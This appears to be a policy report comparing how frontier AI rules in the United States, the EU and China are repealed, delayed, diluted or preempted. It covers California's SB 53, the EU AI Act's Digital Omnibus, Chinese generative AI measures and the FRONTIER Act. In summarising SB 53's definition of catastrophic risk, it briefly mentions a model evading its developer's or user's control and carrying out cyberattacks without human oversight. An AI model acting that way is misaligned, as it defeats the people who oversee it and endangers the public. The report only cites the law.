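# How durable are frontier AI rules in the United States, the European Union and China?

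## The rules in question and what it means for them to last

Frontier AI rules are the laws, regulations and company commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The United States, the European Union and China have all made such rules since 2023, and all three have postponed, narrowed, replaced or tried to override some of them. This matters even for rules that remain law, because a company has little reason to prepare for a duty it expects to be removed before it takes effect.

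### What the rules cover

A frontier model is, roughly, the latest model from a leading laboratory. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and in the United States they have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, uses the same number. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, but developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply.

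The harms at issue are large and, so far, mostly hypothetical. SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Much of the political fight over "AI regulation" is about biased hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots that talk to children, which mostly fall under other laws.

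In the United States, the frontier rules are state laws, and Congress has passed no federal equivalent. California, New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) require developers of the largest models to write protocols to guard against catastrophe, and Illinois also requires an independent audit. These transparency laws mainly require disclosure, and developers do not need official approval before releasing a model.

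The EU has a single statute, the AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024. One set of duties covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Extra duties apply where the most capable of these models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm. Another set of duties covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or as a safety component of a regulated product.

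China has no general AI law, though officials have repeatedly promised one. Its ministries and agencies have instead issued departmental rules on particular services, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. These rules bind companies but rank below laws and State Council regulations.

Companies have also published safety pledges. These have no legal force by themselves, but a statute can give them some. The think tank Brookings describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

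### Four tests of durability

People can reasonably disagree today about whether the AI Act has lasted. Durability here means how well a rule does over time on four tests: whether it is still in force, whether its original dates have held, whether it still requires what it did at the start, and whether anyone enforces it. Doing well on one test is a poor guide to how a rule does on the others.

The EU's high-risk duties pass the first test because the Act has remained law, but they fail the second because they were delayed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The guide also notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

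Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Its demanding requirements were still intact in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a notice-based replacement. Colorado still has an AI law, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A count of AI laws by title would list Colorado's as having survived, so counting by duties is more accurate.

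A rule can stay in force while its requirements are weakened, and it is often harder to judge whether such a rule has lasted. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new paragraph that lets the European Commission limit some duties for high-risk AI in regulated products if the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The detailed acts that the Commission must adopt by August 2, 2027 will determine whether this change weakens the rule or removes duplicate paperwork.

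Enforcement is the hardest test for outsiders to judge. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. Until then, without a public lawsuit, outsiders would struggle to tell whether developers are obeying the law or ignoring it.

### Five ways a rule fails

Repeal removes the rule, whether or not another replaces it. Delay postpones the date its duties take effect. Dilution keeps the rule in force but reduces what it requires, by exempting some firms, narrowing a definition or raising a threshold. Dilution can happen with very little notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a Commerce Department official could raise the computation and revenue thresholds by regulation, releasing some developers from their duties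 without another vote in Congress.

Displacement happens when a higher law overrides a lower one. The lower rule may stay in the statute book unchanged but have no legal effect. Non-enforcement happens when officials leave a valid rule unused because they lack staff, money or will, and it requires no change in the law.

Delay is sometimes the mildest of the five. The European Parliament said it postponed the high-risk duties to make sure that the necessary standards and support measures were in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A duty accomplishes little if it takes effect before anyone knows how to meet it. But delay also gives opponents more time to change a rule before any company has paid to comply with it. Colorado's legislature, for example, postponed its act in 2025 and replaced it the following year.

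### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In the United States, federal law can displace state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes two forms. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption, either because federal regulation fills the whole field or because the state rule conflicts with federal law. For both forms, courts treat Congress's purpose as decisive.

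How much state law disappears depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and one state gave them 72 hours, the state's shorter deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

If the federal law's 15-day deadline is a floor, the state's 72-hour deadline still applies to the developers it covers because it is stricter. A neighboring state's 30-day deadline would be overridden because it is weaker than the federal minimum. If the federal law is a ceiling, it overrides the 72-hour deadline too, and no state may require developers to act in fewer than 15 days.

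Many US federal laws set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, and many others set a ceiling, which doesn't. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the health privacy rules under HIPAA as an example of a floor and the federal cigarette labeling act as an example of a ceiling. The EU's AI Act also contains a small floor, because it lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

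If Congress wrote no preemption clause, a developer could still obey both rules by reporting within 72 hours. The state's deadline would therefore be preempted only if a court concluded that it obstructed a federal goal, such as a uniform deadline. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has sometimes found such goals, and that it has applied its presumption against preemption inconsistently. They also warn that courts may infer preemption beyond the words of an express clause. A badly drafted floor could therefore protect less state law than Congress intended.

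Floors are also hard to apply because real statutes differ in several ways at once. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but one statute might require faster reports from fewer companies, and another slower reports plus an outside audit. Somebody has to decide which is "more protective", and that decision determines which law survives.

A moratorium is blunter than either. It bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress need not replace those laws with any federal duty.

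Congress is considering whether federal AI rules should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which is a ceiling in substance. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, released an outline that would convert the clause to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

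### Competitive pressure

Much of the push to weaken these rules comes from competition, and it comes at three levels.

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month's advantage, so a voluntary promise puts the firms that keep it at a disadvantage. A law that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It did not attribute this gap to competition, though competition would produce a similar one.

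US states and EU member states compete for investment, and the fear is that a strict law will send the next data center or head office across the border. There is less evidence that this fear decides votes than the talk about it suggests. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that governors vetoed or derailed earlier and broader AI bills that they considered too onerous for the industry's development, which is consistent with this fear. But it also reports more state AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and California legislated even though it has more of the industry to lose than any other state. An EU member state cannot attract a company by exempting it from the AI Act, because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A member state's government that wants to please investors has to argue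 for looser rules in Brussels or go easy on enforcement at home.

The third contest is between the United States, the EU and China. President Trump has argued that a patchwork of state rules is too risky in a race with China for AI superiority. The European Commission introduced its Omnibus proposal with a commitment to make the EU more competitive and reduce regulatory burdens. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about American labs. No legislature can remove this pressure alone, because its laws bind foreign rivals only when they sell into its market.

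### The case for loosening and the case for keeping

Those who want lighter or fewer rules in the United States argue mainly that rules should be uniform across states. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation" at a critical time for American competitiveness. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel on December 1, 2026 that inconsistent definitions and duties weigh most on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave difficult states. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, adding that what matters is whether the country has a harmonized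 approach.

CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the result depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Neither figure is much evidence about frontier rules in particular. The 131 laws cover all kinds of AI issues, while the FRONTIER Act's summary lists just three state frontier-safety statutes as examples of its targets. Small firms, which Schruers worries about most, rarely train models at 10²⁶ operations. The patchwork argument is much stronger for rules on chatbots and hiring tools than for rules on catastrophic risk.

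Those who want to keep the rules answer that the risk is serious, that voluntary practice has been uneven, and that Congress has not passed rules of its own. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah whose own frontier bill failed in 2026, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. He objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, executive director of EPIC, accepted that a national law could bring consistency but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

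So the two camps are closer on uniformity than their slogans suggest. Butler could accept a single standard if it were high enough, and Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Frontier laws mostly address those risks. The two men disagree with the industry about how strict the federal standard should be and whether states must give up their own rules before it exists. Neither man expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year.

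## How executive orders, statutes, EU regulations and Chinese rules are changed or repealed

How easily a government can undo a frontier AI rule depends on the type of legal instrument that created it. A US president can revoke an executive order alone, in a day. Changing the EU's AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. In all three systems, officials can also weaken a rule without repealing it, which usually requires fewer people to agree.

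### US executive orders

An executive order is a president's formal instruction to the federal government. Its authority comes from the Constitution or from a power Congress delegated by statute. A president may amend or revoke any earlier order, including a predecessor's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Congress does not vote on the change, and there is no public comment period.

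President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected those models and the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies many other tasks. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, so it lasted less than 15 months.

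Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens with complaints about inflation, diversity programs and the border. The AI order was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda it rescinded, by Trump's count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Trump reported the revocation to Congress eight weeks later in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), but the revocation did not need Congress's approval.

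Some of the work agencies did under Biden's order survived after Trump revoked it. Three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review that work and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. What happened to each piece then depended on its legal basis and on what the new officials thought of it.

The reporting duty ended immediately. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it. A final regulation would probably have remained in force after the order ended, at least until Commerce repealed it through a separate procedure.

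The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because the order had not named it. The Commerce Department had announced the institute within days of the order, as an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that would test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward national security and American competitiveness. He could do this without asking Congress because no statute protected the institute's original purpose. The center continued to test models.

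In April 2025 the White House budget office also replaced Biden's guidance on how agencies use AI, but it kept the requirements for a chief AI officer at each agency and for extra safeguards on high-impact uses. The 10²⁶ threshold is now in California's SB 53, which a president cannot repeal by executive order.

Congress can make an executive order last by writing its text into a statute. It can also pass a law overriding an order that rests on powers Congress delegated, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. It cannot directly revoke an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives only to the president, though it can try to withhold the money needed to carry it out.

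### US federal and state statutes

Congress repeals a statute the same way it makes one. Under Article I of the Constitution, the House and the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. The Constitution requires only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's own rules require 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can usually block one. The main exception is a budget procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but allows senators to strike provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue.

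Congress has no minimum time for passing a bill and can do so in days if its leaders agree. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act will die on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Democrats reportedly won both houses in November, but to enact any AI law they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

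An administration can weaken a federal statute without a vote in Congress. The responsible agency can rewrite the regulations under the statute. This means publishing a proposal, taking comments and defending the result in court, and it often takes a year or more. The agency can also bring fewer cases, since courts seldom order an agency to enforce a law against a particular company.

A state's legislature and governor can repeal its statutes, a court can block them, and Congress can preempt them. Repeal is often quick, although many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so it may have to wait for the next session. Colorado's legislature and governor replaced the state's AI act two years after enacting it.

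A federal judge can act faster by issuing a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law during the lawsuit, within weeks or months of the complaint. A developer might argue that a disclosure law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, or that a state is regulating too much commerce outside its borders. The judge need only find that the challenger is likely to win and meets the other conditions for an injunction, such as showing that it would likely suffer irreparable harm.

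A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 could only direct federal officials to use other means against state AI laws. A state's attorney general, however, can choose not to enforce a statute. SB 53 is vulnerable to this because only the attorney general can seek penalties under it.

### EU regulations

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, and no national parliament can repeal it. Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose legislation, with few exceptions. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, so even a large majority in Parliament could not start a repeal without the Commission.

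After the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council must agree on one text. At first reading, Parliament needs a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three largest cannot block a law on population alone. The Council generally needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes.

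The first reading of an EU law has no deadline. If the European Parliament and the Council still disagree after it, each has three months for a second reading, which they can extend by one month. A committee with members from both then tries to settle any remaining differences.

The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, passed at first reading. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on June 16, the Council made its decision on June 29, and the final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is dated July 8. The process took 231 days from proposal to signature, about a fifth of the time the original Act took between April 2021 and June 2024. Amending a law is often faster than writing one because negotiators can leave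 most of the old compromises alone.

### What the Commission can change alone

The European Commission can change parts of the AI Act without a new law. Its strongest tool is the delegated act, a binding measure that amends or fills in the less essential parts of a statute. *Article 97*, the Commission's online text of the Act's clause on these powers, lists what they cover. The Commission can adjust the computation threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. It can also edit the list of high-risk uses, though it may remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower overall protection.

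Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the delegated act takes effect. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Opponents of a delegated act must therefore gather the votes to block it, whereas an ordinary amendment to the AI Act requires its supporters to gather the votes to pass it.

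Parliament or the Council can also revoke these powers at any time, but acts already in force would remain in force. Most of the powers run for five years from August 1, 2024, and renew automatically unless either institution opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. The first deadline is therefore around the start of May 2029. The power that the Omnibus added, to limit duties for AI in regulated products, runs for five years from July 27, 2026.

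Guidelines are even easier to change, because the Commission can rewrite them without Parliament's consent. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But companies will consult the guidelines to decide whether a duty applies to them long before any case reaches the court.

Codes of practice work in a similar way for GPAI models. Experts, companies and other interested groups draft a code under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A softer code would lower what the Commission expects of signatories without any amendment to the Act. Only the Commission can enforce the GPAI duties, so they could go unenforced if it were reluctant to act.

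### Chinese laws, regulations and rules

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the constitution first, followed by laws, administrative regulations from the State Council (China's cabinet), and departmental rules from ministries and agencies. Technical standards are not part of this ranking. Some are mandatory and others are officially voluntary, but regulators can use either kind to judge whether a service complies.

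China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full about once a year. Its Standing Committee meets much more often and can make and amend most laws. Between full sessions, it can also amend laws passed by the full NPC, as long as the amendments do not contradict those laws' basic principles.

A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three reviews, which typically take six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature. One review is enough in an emergency, or for a partial amendment on which the relevant parties broadly agree. To pass, a bill needs the votes of a majority of all committee members. China's president promulgates the law but cannot veto it. Repeal follows the same procedures.

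The Standing Committee can change what a law does without amending its text, either by suspending some provisions for a fixed period and within a defined scope or by issuing an interpretation with the same authority as the law. The State Council can similarly suspend parts of its own regulations. To amend a regulation, it approves a revised draft, usually at an executive meeting, and the premier signs it.

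In China, a departmental rule needs only approval at a ministry's own meeting and the ministry head's signature. When a matter falls under several departments, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. The heads of seven agencies signed the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), yet the final text came out in July, only about three months after the public draft in April. The State Council can modify or annul any departmental rule it considers inappropriate, and the Legislation Law does not require it to get the consent of the ministries that wrote the rule.

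A departmental rule also depends on the laws above it. A ministry may not use a rule to increase companies' obligations unless it has a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The generative AI measures cite four such laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. If the Standing Committee changed those laws, it could weaken or strengthen the measures' legal basis.

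The word "interim" in the title of the generative AI measures signals that the agencies expect to revise them, but it sets no expiry date. The word has a separate, technical meaning for State Council regulations. Under its *Regulation Regarding Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Ordinances* (2001), the State Council uses it for regulations that it makes under special authorization from the NPC or its Standing Committee. The generative AI measures are departmental rules, which the *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017) allows ministries to title "provisions" or "measures" but not "regulations".

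That revision could take decades. China's value-added tax began under provisional regulations in 1994, and the law that replaced them took effect only on January 1, 2026 (EY, 2025). The Legislation Law now limits the NPC's special authorizations to five years unless the authorizing decision sets another period, but it sets no such limit for departmental rules.

Chinese regulators can also change what a rule means in practice by revising a technical standard, running an enforcement campaign against one kind of content, or approving new services faster or more slowly. An announced bill is weaker than any of these rules, because the State Council can adjust its yearly legislative plan during the year. In its 2026 plan, the Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation but did not include an AI law among the 14 drafts due for submission that year (translated in the National Law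 Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026).

### Counting veto players

One way to compare these procedures is by their veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

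The preferences of those who must agree to change a law matter as much as their number. In a simple example, AI laws are rated from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict), and the current law is at 6. The president wants 2, one house of the legislature wants 4, and each will accept any change that brings the law closer to what it wants. The president accepts anything below 6 and the house accepts anything between 2 and 6, so they can agree on any point between 2 and 6.

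Adding a second house that wants 3 changes nothing, because it would accept all of those points too. If the second house wants 7 instead, it accepts only points between 6 and 8, so no proposal satisfies everyone and the law stays at 6. The "winset" is Tsebelis's term for the range of changes that all the players would accept, and policy is more stable when the winset is smaller.

Whoever writes the proposal also gains an advantage. If only the president and the first house had to agree, a president making a take-it-or-leave-it offer would choose a point just above 2, while the house, if it made the offer, would choose 4. This is why the Commission's exclusive right to propose laws matters even though it has no vote on the final text.

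The table compares the main instruments on these terms.

| Instrument | Whose consent a repeal needs | Pace | How it can weaken without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president | One day | Agencies carry it out slowly or narrowly |
| US federal statute | House, Senate (usually 60 votes) and president; or two-thirds of each house | No minimum; bills die after two years | New regulations, smaller budgets, fewer cases |
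| US state statute | Legislature and governor; a court or Congress can also override it | Colorado replaced its act after two years | Postponement, or an attorney general who does not sue |
| EU regulation | Commission (to propose), Parliament and Council | 231 days for the Digital Omnibus | Delegated acts, guidelines, codes, weak enforcement |
| Chinese law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Typically 6 to 14 months; one review in some cases | Temporary suspension, official interpretation |
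| State Council regulation | State Council | No fixed minimum | Temporary suspension, weak enforcement |
| Chinese departmental rule | The issuing departments, or the State Council | About three months to make the generative AI measures | New standards, changed enforcement |
| Company pledge | The company | Any time | Looser internal judgments about risk |

Veto player theory fits Executive Order 14110, which had one veto player and was revoked on the first day that player wanted it gone. Having few veto players makes a rule easy to change, but somebody still has to want to change it, so counting the players alone explains other cases less well. Changing the AI Act required three institutions to cooperate, yet they postponed its high-risk duties in 231 days because all three accepted a delay. China's provisional tax regulations had far fewer formal protections and lasted 32 years.

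The obstacles that protect existing rules also block new ones. Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, so the Senate's 60-vote requirement currently protects developers from federal duties, and California's and New York's laws from a federal limit on what states can require. If Congress passed such a limit, the same requirement would make it hard to repeal.

When a rule has a future start date, deadlock can make the law stricter in practice. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the duties for listed high-risk uses would have begun in August 2026 if nobody had acted, so even a government that was content with the existing situation had a reason to vote for change.

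The theory also deals with decisions to change policy, but some rules weaken without any such decision. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss some of them. Lowering the threshold to cover them would still require someone's consent.

China is the hardest case to assess because its formal procedures don't reliably show who decides. The Legislation Law puts lawmaking under the leadership of the Communist Party. When the NPC amended that law in 2023, the vote was 2,924 to 12 with 11 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*. With votes that lopsided, the majority requirement hardly restrains the leadership. In Tsebelis's terms, bodies that look like separate veto players on paper may count as only one, because the Party controls them.

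China's leaders cannot always produce or remove a rule quickly, because ministries compete for control of policy and the leadership has to settle those disputes or leave them open. Ministries may be blocking the promised general AI law, or the leadership may be in no hurry to pass it. The public record makes it hard to tell which.

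## Congress and the attempts to override state AI laws, 2025-2026

Congress could displace state AI laws with a single statute, and Republicans have been trying to pass one since May 2025. None of their attempts has become law. The first would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal duties in their place. The latest proposal, which a Democrat is drafting, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

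### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget package. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with a few exceptions, such as laws that made AI easier to deploy.

Republicans used the budget procedure to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. That procedure is meant for provisions about money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on $500 million in new broadband funding. States that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

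Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with more exceptions, then withdrew from the agreement a day later. The consumer group Public Citizen described the opposition as an alliance that included social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals as well as Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

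### The defense bill and the White House framework

Trump revived the idea on November 18, 2025, when he urged Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defense policy bill or to pass it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the same day that they were considering it. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so party leaders often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own.

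This attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. The Senate's rules explain much of the failure. A defense bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven other senators would have had to accept a ban that Public Citizen complained had no federal guardrails. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was the wrong place for the ban. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal officials to act against state laws without waiting for Congress.

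On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Unlike the moratorium, the framework called for some federal standard to replace the state rules, but it changed no state law itself. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA welcomed it. The civil liberties group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Any bill to create such a standard would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and a minimal standard gave Democrats little reason to support it.

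### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a fuller bill, according to the legal think tank LawAI. On June 4, 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In an accompanying op-ed, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes, they argued that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it.

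The draft paired federal duties for large AI developers with a limit on state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 15 days, and undergo audits twice a year by private organizations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. States would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That bar would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI after its release.

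The line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the draft would displace two California measures: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. Training data clearly belongs to development. A watermark law could count as regulating either development or use, because the watermark appears on what the public sees but a developer has to build the tool that adds it.

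Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, criticized the preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Some opposition also came from industry (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

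A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year bar, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Even a temporary bar can have lasting effects. States could enforce their existing laws again once it lapsed, but a legislature that had not yet acted would start three years late, and Congress might renew the bar.

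The draft was also too broad to move easily as one bill. Saxena reports that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, so its sponsors split it up. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July. The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

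### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending tests use totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
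| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed organization for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

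Because the July bill counts spending as well as revenue, its large tier can include young companies with little revenue. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion on AI and earned only $60 million in three years would be in that tier, but it would have fallen below the June draft's $500 million revenue cutoff.

The yearly audit of large developers would test whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The assessment of very large developers would be more demanding, because the licensed organization would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, but it provides no method for weighing them. For example, an assessor might have to compare faster drug research with a small chance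 of a pandemic.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, which the Secretary could renew after a new finding. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. California's SB 53 gives state officials no such power, so on this point the federal bill is stricter than the best-known state law it would displace. The same section would bar the president and every other federal official from restricting a model on these grounds by any other means.

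A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed regulations. That official could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

### What Section 9 bars and what it keeps

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, external auditing or incident reporting.

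The word "new" could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, or any duty beyond those in the federal law. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan said in July that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which supports the second reading. California could still argue for the first in court.

The bar may also reach developers who would have no obligations under the federal law. Section 9 covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, and its incident-reporting part covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state might lose the power to demand incident reports from a developer whose models fall below 10²⁶ operations, even though the federal law would not require them either. The parts on disclosure and audits are probably narrower, because they concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of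 frontier models.

The July bill has no expiry date. The June draft had a three-year limit, which people still attribute to the July bill. Keith reports that at the December 1 panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" as too long. His complaint applies even more strongly to a bar that would last until Congress repealed it.

The bill's bar on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor under federal law for at least another year. Until then, states could not enforce their own versions of those duties.

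Section 9(c), the savings clause, lists the powers states would keep. They could apply general laws that do not target AI developers, such as fraud statutes, and regulate businesses and people that use AI, including through privacy, civil rights and consumer protection law, as long as they placed no duties on developers about how to develop, train, evaluate or release a model. They could also protect minors from harms caused by AI and set terms for the AI that state agencies buy or use. AB 2013, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive, because the training-data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

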